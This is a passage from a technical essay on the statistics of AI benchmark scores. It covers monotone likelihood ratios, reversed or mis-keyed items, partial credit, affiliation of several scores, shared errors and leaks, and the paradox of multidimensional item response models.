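P(k + 1 | H) / P(k + 1 | L) ≥ P(k | H) / P(k | L)

This is the MLR for neighbouring totals, and chaining such steps extends it to any two totals. In the example, a weak system is as likely to solve two items as one. Raising its probability on the third item from 0.2 to 0.4 makes solving two items 1.29 times as likely as solving one. Raising the other two probabilities as well brings the ratio to 3.27.

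Ghurye and Wallace first proved the theorem in 1959, as a by-product of more general results. Grayson's direct proof was long and also required smooth success curves, which excludes abilities that improve in steps. Huynh (1994), in *A New Proof for Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, offered a shorter proof based on a known inequality, but Ünlü found that the inequality doesn't always apply. If a stronger system improves on only one of four items, for example, the inequality contains a term equal to 0/0. Ünlü proves the weaker inequality that the theorem needs by matching the terms on its two sides. (The printed proof doesn't check that it never uses the same match twice, but a suitable matching exists.)

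### What the total leaves out

The theorem is about total scores, and two systems with the same total may have solved different items. In the three-item example, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 for a system that solved only the second item and 0.34 for one that solved only the first. The ratio of 0.39 for a total of 1 averages over these two cases and the case where only the third item was solved.

The total loses no information about θ under the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty. Under more flexible models, an analyst could do better by giving more weight to items that separate systems more sharply, but she would have to estimate the weights, and bad estimates can cancel the advantage. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) compared the plain total with a standard model-based estimate of θ on simulated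 tests whose items differed in sharpness. In many of the simulations the total correlated better with the true θ, and it was never much worse. This is encouraging for AI benchmarks, because a team may have results from only a few dozen AI systems, far too few to estimate weights reliably.

### Items that succeed or fail together

Suppose a test asks two yes-or-no questions about the same chart. A weak system can't read the chart and guesses each answer separately. A strong one usually either reads the chart correctly and gets both answers right or misreads it and gets both wrong. Each item is monotone, because the strong system answers it correctly 60% of the time and the weak one 50%. But the items are not conditionally independent, and the total has no MLR:

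| Items solved | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Strong system | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Probability of strong | 26% | 5% | 35% |

A system that gets both answers wrong is more likely to be strong than one that gets a single answer right. This happens because the strong system's answers are tied together, which spreads out its totals, as in the earlier example of errors that grow with capability. If both systems always got either both answers right or both wrong, a higher total would again suggest a stronger system. The risk of a reversed order is greatest when some systems treat a group of items as one problem and others treat them as several. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each group of related items a single pass or fail.

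A test that draws on several abilities breaks the first condition and raises problems of its own.

### Items that stronger systems fail

An item is reversed, at least between two particular levels, if the system at the higher level is less likely to solve it. Suppose a weaker system solves two items with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, and a stronger one solves them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. The second item is reversed:

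| Items solved | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Stronger system | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.75 | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| Probability of stronger | 30% | 17% | 25% |

Both systems solve 1.1 items on average, and of the three possible totals, 0 is the best evidence that a system is the stronger one. The individual answers are far more informative than the total. Solving only the first item favours the stronger system by a likelihood ratio of 28, and solving only the second favours the weaker system by a ratio of 12, but both results give a total of 1.

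In a longer test, a single reversed item mainly distorts the highest scores. Suppose nine ordinary items each have a success probability of 0.5 for a weak system and 0.7 for a strong one. A tenth item has a wrong answer key that matches a mistake weak systems tend to make, so they get credit 90% of the time and strong systems only 10%. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.7 for a total of 7 to 2.6 for 8 and 3.2 for 9, then falls to 2.3 for 10, because a perfect score requires a wrong answer on the tenth item. If the reversal were mild, with probabilities of 0.6 for weak systems and 0.5 for strong ones on that item, the ratio would keep rising and reach 17 for a perfect score. Monotone items are therefore sufficient but not necessary for an MLR.

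A reversed item isn't necessarily faulty. In 2022 and 2023, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected eleven tasks on which larger language models tended to do worse than smaller ones. One task asked a model to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead. Google researchers then tested a larger model, PaLM, and found that performance recovered at the largest size on six of the eleven tasks. An item that ranks small and medium models in the wrong order may therefore rank medium and large ones correctly.

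*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such U-shaped curves. Its model allows for several unobserved ways of reaching each answer, and their relative weights shift with ability. Lee and Jo prove that, in this model, an item's success curve can dip and recover only if there are at least two ways to get the right answer. On the saying task, a small language model might succeed because it doesn't know the saying, and a large one because it follows the instruction. A medium-sized one might fail because it knows the saying but doesn't reliably follow the instruction.

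### How many items are reversed

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for reversed items in six benchmarks with a method they call BSDProbe. They used three sets of six open models: one from the Qwen3 family, one from Qwen2.5, and one that mixed several families. Each model answered every item 20 times. For each benchmark, Hu and colleagues ranked the models in each set by accuracy and checked whether the more accurate models succeeded more often on each item.

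Real success rates will sometimes dip by chance, so the method measures how badly an item departs from a monotone pattern. For each item, it finds the non-decreasing sequence of success rates that best fits the six observed rates. If c(i) is the observed rate for model i and m(i) is the fitted one, the statistic is

D = 2 × 20 × Σ KL(c(i), m(i))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a trial with success probability c(i) and one with success probability m(i), computed with natural logarithms. D is zero if the observed rates never fall and grows with the number and size of the reversals.

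Hu and colleagues then simulated results for 217 patterns of success rates that never fall, 200,000 times each. They flagged an item if, under every one of these patterns, a D at least as large as the item's turned up in no more than about 5% of simulations. The table gives the percentage of items flagged:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
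| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (short factual answers) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

If every item were monotone and the ranking correct, the method should flag at most about 5% of items, and usually fewer, because the cut-off allows for the least favourable of the 217 patterns. The MATH results are therefore close to what chance might produce, but the GPQA results are not.

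This doesn't show that half of GPQA is faulty, because the method treats the ranking of models as known, although it comes from the same answers. On GPQA, part of that ranking is little better than luck. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and the three smallest Qwen2.5 models scored between 25% and 29%. The smallest beat the next one up by only three questions out of 448. A guessing model may also choose the same option in most of its 20 attempts at a question, so it can get nearly full marks by luck while a better model gets none.

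The flags also depend on which models are tested. GSM8K's flag rate is 4% with the Qwen2.5 models and 28% with the mixed set, in which models from different families may have different strengths. When Hu and colleagues used only three of the six Qwen3 models, including the weakest and strongest, 66% to 95% of items kept the same verdict, depending on the benchmark and the models used. All these models are small by current standards, so the rates may not hold for frontier systems.

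### What is wrong with flagged items

Some flagged items do have clear faults. A GSM8K question asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 AM and 11 PM at a rate of 30 every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 1,800, but the answer key has 360 because whoever wrote it assumed he stopped at 11 AM. Six Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, had 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 answers marked correct out of 20 each. The three largest got zero because they answered 1,800 every time. The best non-decreasing fit is a flat line at 23%, and D is 81.

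Two options in an MMLU question name the same fallacy, one in English and one in Latin. One model chose the English name every time and got full marks, while a larger one always chose the Latin name and got none. On a MATH problem, the benchmark's solution was right, but the software Hu and colleagues used to extract the answer picked up the wrong number, an error that changing the questions would not have fixed.

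Hu and colleagues say that a flag is a reason to inspect an item, since it could also reflect a scoring problem or a model's particular strengths. They also describe other ways to find suspect items. Truong and colleagues look at how success on an item relates to success on other items and to the total score. Hardy and colleagues measure whether scores on different items rise together, without assuming a particular shape for the relationship. Land and Bikel look for items that poorly fit a statistical model of the answers. Gema and colleagues had experts check the questions, which is slower but can show what is wrong.

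Correcting a wrong answer key can turn a reversed item into a useful one. Deleting every flagged item is riskier, because the flags depend on a ranking based on the current scores. An item that a lower-ranked model solves and a higher-ranked one fails might be faulty, or it might be evidence that the ranking is wrong. If the team always deletes such items, the remaining ones will agree more closely with the ranking, whether or not the ranking is right.

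Hu and colleagues also used their method to choose subsets of 100 items. Subsets chosen with the Qwen3 models ranked those models almost exactly as the full benchmarks did. But when they chose MATH items with either of the other two sets of models, the rank correlation with the full benchmark fell to about 0.75 or less.

### Whether every item has to be monotone

A benchmark with hundreds of items will almost certainly contain some reversed ones. Sijtsma and colleagues cite a theorem by Stout that requires only the average success probability across items to rise with θ. If that average rises steadily enough and the items depend on one another only weakly, a suitably rescaled total approaches θ as the test gets longer. This explains why a long test can work despite some bad items, though it doesn't guarantee that every pair of totals in a finite test will be in the right order.

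For example, a test ten times as long as the earlier ten-item one would have 90 ordinary items and 10 reversed ones. Weak systems would average 54 and strong ones 64. The likelihood ratio would rise until a total of about 91 and fall only beyond that, where neither kind of system is likely to score. But that range can't be ignored as models improve, because a model that gave the right answer to nearly every question would score about 90. A higher total would mostly be evidence that the model shared the key's mistakes or had seen the key.

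Lee and Jo propose another condition for the whole test, that as θ rises, the probability of solving all the items must never fall and the probability of failing all of them must never rise. They prove that this is enough for a weighted score to order systems correctly, if each item's weight depends on how sharply it separates systems at a given level of ability. It isn't enough for an unweighted total to do so. The original ten-item test satisfies the condition for its two levels, since a strong system is more likely than a weak one to score 10 and less likely to score 0, but a total of 10 is still weaker evidence of strength than a total of 9.

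Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024) argue in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* that models of test answers should always require monotone items, meaning that the chance of a correct answer never falls as θ rises. They imagine a test with one mathematics question and one reading question. If the chance of success on each question can rise and fall freely with θ, a single θ can reproduce all four combinations of right and wrong answers perfectly, but a higher θ no longer means more of anything. Models that allow this often fit real data better, and Wallmark and colleagues suspect that this is because they combine several abilities in one scale.

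Their objection is strongest when an analyst infers θ from the same answers she uses to draw the curves. It is weaker when the evidence comes from outside the test. For the stapling question, arithmetic shows which models answered correctly, and forcing the item's curve to be monotone would hide the error in the answer key.

### Partial credit

The theorem covers only items that a system either solves or fails. Many agentic tasks, in which a system works through a series of steps, give partial credit instead. Suppose a test has one ordinary item worth 1 point, which a weak system solves 20% of the time and a strong one 80%. It also has a long task worth up to 2 points, on which both systems score 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The long task gives no evidence about strength, but it puts the totals in the wrong order:

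| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Strong system | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Probability of strong | 6% | 36% | 10% | 50% |

A total of 1 usually means that the system solved the ordinary item, while a total of 2 usually means that it completed the long task. The proof fails because the scores on the long task are not log-concave, since 0.1² is less than 0.45 × 0.45. If these probabilities were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the likelihood ratio would rise with the total. A single item with partial credit can also lack an MLR, even though higher scores on it may be more common among strong systems.

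Psychometricians have known about this for decades but don't usually consider it serious. According to Sijtsma and colleagues, Hemker and others showed in 1997 that the posteriors for θ need not be ordered by total score under standard models of partial credit. In 2005, van der Ark simulated tests under various such models and found that totals usually ordered people correctly, with only minor errors between neighbouring scores. Van der Ark and Bergsma later proved that, for a wide range of these models, a weaker ordering still holds between the group scoring above a given total and the group scoring at or below it. In the example above, too, reaching any single pass mark is evidence for the strong system, because that system is more likely to reach each one.

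These findings come from models of how people answer tests. Long agentic tasks may cause more trouble, because an early mistake can ruin an attempt that would otherwise have earned full marks. This makes intermediate scores rare. A benchmark team can avoid the problem by counting only complete solutions. Doing so discards information about partial progress, but the theorem then applies if its three conditions hold.

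## Several scores at once: affiliated signals

A developer usually has scores from more than one test. Even if each test has an MLR on its own, a higher score on one may not justify raising the estimate of θ when the other scores stay the same. That depends on how the scores are related. The standard condition comes from auction theory, where Milgrom and Weber (1982) called it affiliation in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*. They used it to analyse auctions such as those in which oil companies bid for the same tract of land. Each company estimates the same unknown value, much as several tests each measure the same capability.

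### The affiliation inequality

Let z and z′ be two possible outcomes of an evaluation, each a list that gives a value for θ and for every score. Write z ∨ z′ for the list that takes the larger of the two values in each position, and z ∧ z′ for the list that takes the smaller. If f is the joint probability (or density), the variables are affiliated when, for every z and z′,

f(z ∨ z′) × f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) × f(z′)

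Suppose z is a strong system that scores 70 and 40, and z′ is a weak system that scores 50 and 60. Taking the larger value of each variable gives a strong system that scores 70 and 60, and taking the smaller gives a weak system that scores 50 and 40. Affiliation requires the product of the probabilities of these two consistent outcomes to be at least as large as the product for the two mixed outcomes, z and z′.

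With a single score, affiliation is the same as MLR. Take levels H > L and scores x > y, and let z = (H, y) and z′ = (L, x). The inequality becomes

f(H, x) × f(L, y) ≥ f(H, y) × f(L, x)

Each joint probability is a prior probability times a conditional one, so f(H, x) = g(H) f(x | H). Both sides of the inequality contain g(H) g(L), and cancelling it leaves the MLR condition in its cross-multiplied form. Liang notes that with more variables, it is enough to check the inequality for two at a time, holding the rest fixed, provided every outcome has positive probability.

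### Conditionally independent tests

If the scores are conditionally independent, their joint probability with θ is

f(θ, s₁, …, sₙ) = g(θ) × f₁(s₁ | θ) × … × fₙ(sₙ | θ)

If each test has an MLR, every factor satisfies the affiliation inequality. Multiplying these inequalities gives the inequality for the whole product, so the scores and θ are affiliated. Milgrom and Weber prove that, when variables are affiliated, the expected value of any non-decreasing function of them never falls as an observed value rises. A higher score on any test therefore never lowers the expected value of an increasing function of θ. This remains true if some scores are missing or known only to lie within a range.

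As an example, suppose an analyst gives two conditionally independent versions of the first section's test, on which low, middling and high scores have likelihood ratios of 1/6, 1 and 6. Starting from a prior of 20%, the probability that the system is capable becomes:

| | Second low | Second middling | Second high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First low | 0.7% | 4% | 20% |
| First middling | 4% | 20% | 60% |
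| First high | 20% | 60% | 90% |

The estimate rises along every row and down every column. Summaries of the two scores need more care. If a developer reveals only the better score and it is high, the likelihood ratio is 0.84 / 0.19 = 4.4, and the estimate is 52%. If it is the best of five scores, the ratio is only 2.4. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value. Milgrom and Weber cite petroleum engineers who blamed this "winner's curse" for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

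Adding scores can even reverse their order, as in the earlier partial-credit example. If an analyst looked at the ordinary item and the long task separately, a higher score on either would never lead her to lower her estimate.

### Weaker kinds of positive dependence

For a single score, affiliation and MLR are the strongest assumptions in the chain described earlier. The table lists four of the chain's assumptions, from strongest to weakest.

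| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Affiliation (MLR) | The likelihood ratio of a higher level to a lower one never falls as the score rises |
| Stochastic increase | For the prior in use, the posterior after a higher score dominates the posterior after a lower one |
| Association | Any two non-decreasing functions of the score and θ have a covariance of at least zero |
| Positive correlation | The score and θ themselves have a covariance of at least zero |

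Association is easy to satisfy, because it holds whenever we can produce all the variables from independent ingredients by applying non-decreasing functions.

Score and capability can be associated, and positively correlated, without being affiliated. They aren't affiliated on the earlier test that had dominance without MLR, where a middling score was worse evidence of capability than a low one. But we can produce a score on that test by drawing a percentile of luck and looking up the score at that percentile for the system's kind. Because the scores of capable systems dominate, the score never falls as luck or capability rises, so score and capability are associated and positively correlated.

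### Two tests with a shared error

Conditional independence is doubtful when tests share a source of error. A harness that manages memory badly lowers a model's scores on every long task. A lenient grading program raises every score it produces, and a leaked set of answers may cover questions in several benchmarks. In each case, the tests' errors tend to be in the same direction.

Suppose two scores equal θ plus normal errors. The first error has a spread of σ₁ = 1 point, the second has a spread of σ₂ = 2, and the correlation between them is ρ = 0.8. With a flat prior, the best estimate of θ is the weighted average that has the smallest error. The weight on the second score is

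w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) = (1 − 1.6) / (1 + 4 − 3.2) = −0.33

The weight on the first score is 1 − w₂, so

estimate = 1.33 × s₁ − 0.33 × s₂

If both scores are 60, the estimate is 60. If the second score is 63 instead, the estimate falls to 59, and if it is 57, the estimate rises to 61.

This makes sense once we separate out the shared part of the error. Errors have these spreads and this correlation if a disturbance, such as a leak, adds u to the first score and 1.6u to the second, which also has its own noise. The first score then equals θ + u. For a given first score, if capability is one point lower, the disturbance must be one point higher, which makes the second score 0.6 points higher on average. A high second score therefore suggests that the disturbance also raised the first score.

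The reversal occurs even though the second test would do very well in an ordinary validation study and capability and the two scores are associated. If capability varies across systems with a spread of 10, the second score has a correlation of 0.98 with capability and 0.99 with the first score. Capability and the scores are associated because they are non-decreasing functions of θ, u and the extra noise, which are independent.

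The next table shows how the weights depend on the correlation between the errors.

| Error correlation | Weight on first | Weight on second | Spread of the estimate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.74 |

The weight on the second score is negative when ρ > σ₁ / σ₂, which is 0.5 here. At ρ = 0.5, the second score is the first score plus unrelated noise, so it adds no information. Liang uses a similar pair of tests to show that whether a second test is worth having depends on how the tests' errors relate, not just on how accurate each test is.

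When the correlation is above 0.5, the second test becomes useful again as a measure of the shared error. But an analyst should use a negative weight only if she knows the correlation fairly well. The weights of 1.33 and −0.33 beat the first score alone only if the true correlation is above about 0.69. If it is 0.3, they produce an error with a spread of 1.3. If she is unsure of the correlation, she could ignore the less precise test.

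Two tests with equal error spreads never cause this problem, because each gets a weight of one half regardless of their correlation. A shared error reverses the direction of the evidence only if it affects one test more than the other, and that difference must be larger when the first test has more private noise.

### The criterion for normal distributions

For a smooth, positive density, Milgrom and Weber give a convenient test of affiliation: the variables are affiliated if and only if, for every pair i and j,

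∂² ln f / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ ≥ 0

For jointly normal variables, this derivative is the corresponding entry of the inverse covariance matrix with its sign reversed. So normal variables are affiliated exactly when that matrix has no positive entry off its diagonal. Here is the matrix for the example, with a prior spread of 10:

| | θ | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1.26 | −1.67 | 0.42 |
| First score | −1.67 | 2.78 | −1.11 |
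| Second score | 0.42 | −1.11 | 0.69 |

The entry for θ and the second score is 0.42, which is positive, so affiliation fails. No normal prior would change this, because the prior affects only the top-left entry. If the first test is more precise than the second, the scores and θ are affiliated exactly when the error correlation lies between 0 and σ₁ / σ₂. Affiliation therefore allows some positive correlation between errors, as Milgrom and Weber point out for bidders' estimates.

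For a single normal score, positive correlation with capability is enough. An analyst who therefore checks each test against capability separately could easily miss the positive entry.

### Whether affiliation is too much to assume

Economists disagree about how reasonable it is to assume affiliation. De Castro (2007), in *Affiliation, Equilibrium Existence and the Revenue Ranking of Auctions*, shows that affiliation is restrictive in topological, measure-theoretic and statistical senses. Roughly, the first two mean that affiliated distributions make up a tiny part of all possible distributions, and the third means that affiliation is a very demanding form of positive dependence. For example, a table of ten capability levels by ten score bands must satisfy 81 inequalities to be affiliated, one for each block of four neighbouring cells.

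De Castro also shows that the main results auction theorists derive from affiliation don't hold under other definitions of positive dependence. In a later version, *Affiliation, Equilibrium Existence and Revenue Ranking of Auctions*, he argues that the usual intuition for assuming affiliation may mislead and that the other usual justifications aren't compelling. The intuition is that a bidder who finds a painting beautiful will expect others to admire it too. This is a reason to expect some positive dependence, but association or correlation would fit it just as well as affiliation.

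Milgrom and Weber had already conceded that affiliation is restrictive, but defended it because it fits the qualitative features of the auctions they describe and follows from simpler assumptions in some important models, including conditionally independent estimates with an MLR. Economists still use it widely. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021), for example, lists it among the standard conditions in the field. The rarity of affiliated distributions among all possible ones is not decisive evidence against the assumption, because real distributions are not a random draw from that set. Exact independence is at least as rare, and it is often a sensible assumption.

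For an evaluator, this defence is only as good as the case for conditional independence, which is weak if the tests share a harness, a grader or a source of questions. Fortunately, she may need less than affiliation. Milgrom's theorem on good news applies to signals of any kind, so we can treat a pair of scores as one signal. Higher scores then support a higher estimate for every prior as long as, for all levels H > L, the ratio

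f(s₁, s₂ | H) / f(s₁, s₂ | L)

never falls when either score rises. Affiliation also restricts how the scores relate to each other among systems at the same level.

That extra restriction matters when one of the scores is missing. Suppose two tasks share a time limit, so a system that finishes one often runs out of time for the other:

| Tasks solved | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
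| Incapable system | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Capable system | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 |

Someone who sees both results should always raise her estimate of capability if the system solved one more task. But if a report mentions only the first task, solving it is evidence against capability, because 40% of capable systems solve it and 50% of incapable ones do. This happens because systems that solve the first task usually fail the second, which is more informative. If the signals were affiliated, solving the first task could not be evidence against capability.

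### When a second pass is bad news

A shared leak can have a similar effect on simple pass/fail tests. Suppose 10% of systems, whether capable or not, trained on a document that contains some answers to test A and nearly all the answers to test B. These systems pass A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.95. Without the leak, capable systems pass A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, and incapable ones with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05. The two results are independent once we know both capability and whether the system saw the leak. Averaging over the leak gives:

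| Tests passed | Neither | B only | A only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable system | 0.770 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Capable system | 0.127 | 0.064 | 0.509 | 0.302 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.16 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Probability of capability, from 20% before | 4% | 24% | 59% | 46% |

Considered by itself, a pass on A raises the estimate from 20% to 53%, and a pass on B raises it from 20% to 39%. But for a system that has passed A, a pass on B lowers the estimate from 53% to 46%, while a fail raises it to 59%. Incapable systems rarely pass B without having seen the leaked document, so most incapable systems that pass both tests have seen it.

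If the evaluator can find out which systems saw the leak, the problem disappears. Among systems that didn't, the results are conditionally independent, and passing both tests has a likelihood ratio of 8 × 6 = 48. (A hidden second ability can create the same kind of reversal as a hidden leak.)

### Learning about the error from another system

Scores from a different system can also help to measure a shared error. Liang and Madsen (2020), in *Data and Incentives*, study a related problem in which a company, such as a car insurer, predicts each customer's quality partly from the records of similar customers. The outcome for customer i is

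Sᵢ = θᵢ + aᵢ + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the customer's quality, aᵢ is effort and εᵢ is a shock. In one version of the model, customers have related qualities, perhaps because they drive similar routes every day. In the other, their qualities are independent but they experienced the same temporary shock, such as unusual weather on a road they both used.

Liang and Madsen prove that, if the densities are strictly log-concave, a better outcome for Bob raises the estimate of Alice's quality when their qualities are related and lowers it when they share a shock. For example, a storm is a weaker excuse for Alice's accident if Bob drove safely through it.

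The parallel with AI tests isn't exact, because Bob's outcome measures Bob's quality, whereas a second test of a model measures the same capability as the first. The second score is therefore evidence about both capability and the shared error, and its weight is negative only if the evidence about the error is stronger. The parallel is much closer when an evaluator uses the same new harness to test an older model whose capability she already knows.

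Suppose the new model's capability has a prior mean of 50 and a spread of 10. The harness adds an unknown amount to every score, with a mean of zero and a spread of 5, and each score also has its own error with a spread of 2. The capability, the harness's effect and the errors are all normally distributed and independent. The new model scores 76.

| Older model's score | Estimate for the new model | Spread |
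|---|---|---|
| Not available | 70.2 | 4.7 |
| Equal to its known level | 74.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 points above its known level | 69.4 | 2.6 |

Each extra point for the older model lowers the estimate for the new one by about 0.8. The evaluator shouldn't subtract the full 6 points from the new model's score, because part of the older model's surplus may be luck. Liang sets a similar exercise, in which an analyst learns less from the difference between a biased signal and a reading of its bias than from the two values separately.

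The comparison also gives the new model's own score more influence. Each point on that score moves the estimate by 0.93 when the older model is included, up from 0.78 without it. Liang and Madsen prove a general version of this result. As the number of other customers grows, the company's forecast responds more strongly, on average, to a customer's own outcome if the customers share a shock, and less strongly if they share quality.

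### Counting the same evidence twice

Often a shared error leaves the direction of the evidence intact but makes it weaker than it looks. Return to the two three-score tests that led to 90% when both scores were high. Suppose now that there is some chance that the second test contains the same questions as the first and just repeats its score. Otherwise the scores are conditionally independent. For two high scores, the results are:

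| Chance of a repeated score | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 90% |
| 10% | 20 | 83% |
| 50% | 8.7 | 69% |
| 100% | 6 | 60% |

An analyst who multiplies the two ratios of 6 as though the tests were independent counts some of the evidence twice. Even a 10% chance that the second score just repeats the first cuts the combined likelihood ratio by nearly half, because an incapable system gets two independent high scores only 1% of the time but needs only one lucky result when the score is repeated.

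The order of the estimates is still right at every rate of repetition, since no estimate falls when one of the scores rises. This holds even when the repetition rate is 50%, where the scores aren't affiliated because repetition makes pairs of middling scores too common. So finding that scores aren't affiliated doesn't settle whether an analyst can trust the order of the estimates.

Double counting exaggerates reassurance as well as alarm. If there is a 50% chance that the second score just repeats the first, two low scores should lower the probability of capability from 20% to 2.8%, but multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the scores were independent gives 0.7%. A developer who relaxes precautions when the probability falls below 1% would then relax them by mistake.

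The error can grow with the number of tests. The earlier correction for groups of similar prompts applies here too. If n tests are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they provide as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent tests. With ρ = 0.5, ten tests are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and the equivalent number stays below two however many tests are added.

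If ten such tests each have an error spread of 5, the prior has mean 50 and spread 10, and the scores average 76, the estimate should be 72.9, with a spread of 3.5. An analyst who assumes independence gets 75.4, with a spread of 1.6. Her estimate is fairly close, but she is far too confident in it. She puts the probability that capability is below 70 at 0.03%, when it is about 21%.

An evaluator who doesn't know how much two tests overlap can calculate the probability under both extremes. In the repeated-score example, two high scores support a probability between 60%, if the second test adds nothing, and 90%, if it is fully independent. A developer whose threshold for precautions is 50% doesn't need to know the overlap, but one whose threshold is 80% should find out where the questions came from.

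## Tests that draw on more than one hidden ability

Like a leaked document, a second ability can make a second pass count against a system, even if neither test is flawed. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has expert knowledge of biology. She thinks biology knowledge and web search skill are independent, and gives each a prior probability of 30%. Either knowing the biology or being able to look it up is enough to pass task 1. Task 2 is a perfect test of search skill alone.

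| Biology knowledge | Search skill | Prior | After passing task 1 | After passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 21% | 41% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 21% | 41% | 70% |
| No | No | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Total with biology knowledge | | 30% | 59% | 30% |

Passing task 1 raises the probability of biology knowledge to 59%, and then passing task 2 lowers it back to 30%. A system that passed task 1 and failed task 2 would certainly have biology knowledge, since nothing else could explain the pass.

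This is called explaining away. A pass on task 1 has two possible causes, and evidence for one of them removes the reason to believe in the other.

If θ is biology knowledge alone, the premise of affiliation that has failed is conditional independence. Among systems without that knowledge, those that pass task 1 are exactly those that pass task 2. Treating both abilities as hidden parameters restores conditional independence, but then task 1 breaks the affiliation inequality, which requires

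P(pass | both) × P(pass | neither) ≥ P(pass | biology only) × P(pass | search only)

The left side is 1 × 0 and the right side is 1 × 1.

A task that requires both abilities satisfies this inequality but causes the same problem after a failure. If the system fails such a task, the probability that it knows biology falls from 30% to 23%. If it then passes the search test, that probability falls to zero, because a system that can search must have failed the task for lack of biology knowledge.

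In fact, no pass/fail task that draws on two abilities can avoid the problem entirely. Let the chance of passing be p₀ with neither ability, p₁ with biology only, p₂ with search only and p₁₂ with both, and suppose each ability alone raises the chance above p₀. If p₀ is zero, the inequality for a pass fails at once. Otherwise it requires p₁₂ ≥ p₁p₂ / p₀, and therefore

p₁₂ + p₀ − p₁ − p₂ ≥ (p₁ − p₀)(p₂ − p₀) / p₀ > 0

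Applying the same steps to the chances of failing shows that the inequality for a fail holds only if p₁₂ + p₀ − p₁ − p₂ is negative. The inequalities for a pass and a fail therefore can't both hold, so if the abilities are independent to begin with, explaining away occurs after a pass, after a fail, or after both.

### Correct answers that lower an estimate

Psychometricians encountered this problem in school testing. Multidimensional item response models estimate several abilities at once from a person's answers. *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman, 2009) showed that a correct answer can lower the estimate of one of these abilities.

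Their example, quoted in *A simple descriptive method for multidimensional item response theory* (Schollmeyer, Jansen and Augustin, 2017), is about two applicants to a university that requires both language and analytic skills. Jane and Jill give the same answers to every question except the last, which only Jane gets right, yet Jill passes and Jane fails. The last question was hard analytically but needed little language, so Jane's answer suggests that her analytic skills are excellent. Her earlier mistakes must then come from weak language skills, so her language estimate falls below the required level.

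Hooker and colleagues proved that such reversals are bound to be possible in a popular class of models, known as linearly compensatory, if the scorer uses maximum likelihood, which picks the abilities that make the observed answers most probable. The class has these conditions:

- Answers are conditionally independent, given all the abilities.
- The chance of each answer depends only on a weighted sum of the abilities, with no negative weights. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another.
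- The logarithm of that chance is a strictly concave function of the sum, as it is for the usual logistic curve.
- The items carry enough information to separate the abilities, and at least one item draws on more than one of them.

The last condition excludes tests with simple structure, in which each item measures exactly one ability. Maximum-likelihood estimates from these tests never show the paradox, because an answer about search does not affect the estimate for biology.

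### The corrected proof

The original argument also included a rule for finding an item that causes the paradox. A correct answer to the item that gives an ability the smallest relative weight would always lower the estimate of that ability. Jordan and Spiess (2018), in *A New Explanation and Proof of the Paradoxical Scoring Results*, found that this rule holds for two abilities but not for three or more, where comparing an item's weights doesn't reliably show which estimate will fall. In their counterexample, four items with numerical scores have weights of (1, 1, 3), (5, 3, 1), (2, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 1) on three abilities. The first item gives the first ability the smallest relative weight, yet an extra point on it raises the estimate of that ability by 1. The extra point also lowers the estimate of the second ability by about 1.83, although the item gives the two abilities equal weight.

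Jordan and Spiess then proved that the paradox is still unavoidable. Write aᵢ for the list of weights of item i, and ℓᵢ′ for the slope of the log-probability of the answer to it. At the maximum-likelihood estimate θ, these slopes balance in every direction v:

Σ ℓᵢ′(aᵢ · θ) × (aᵢ · v) = 0

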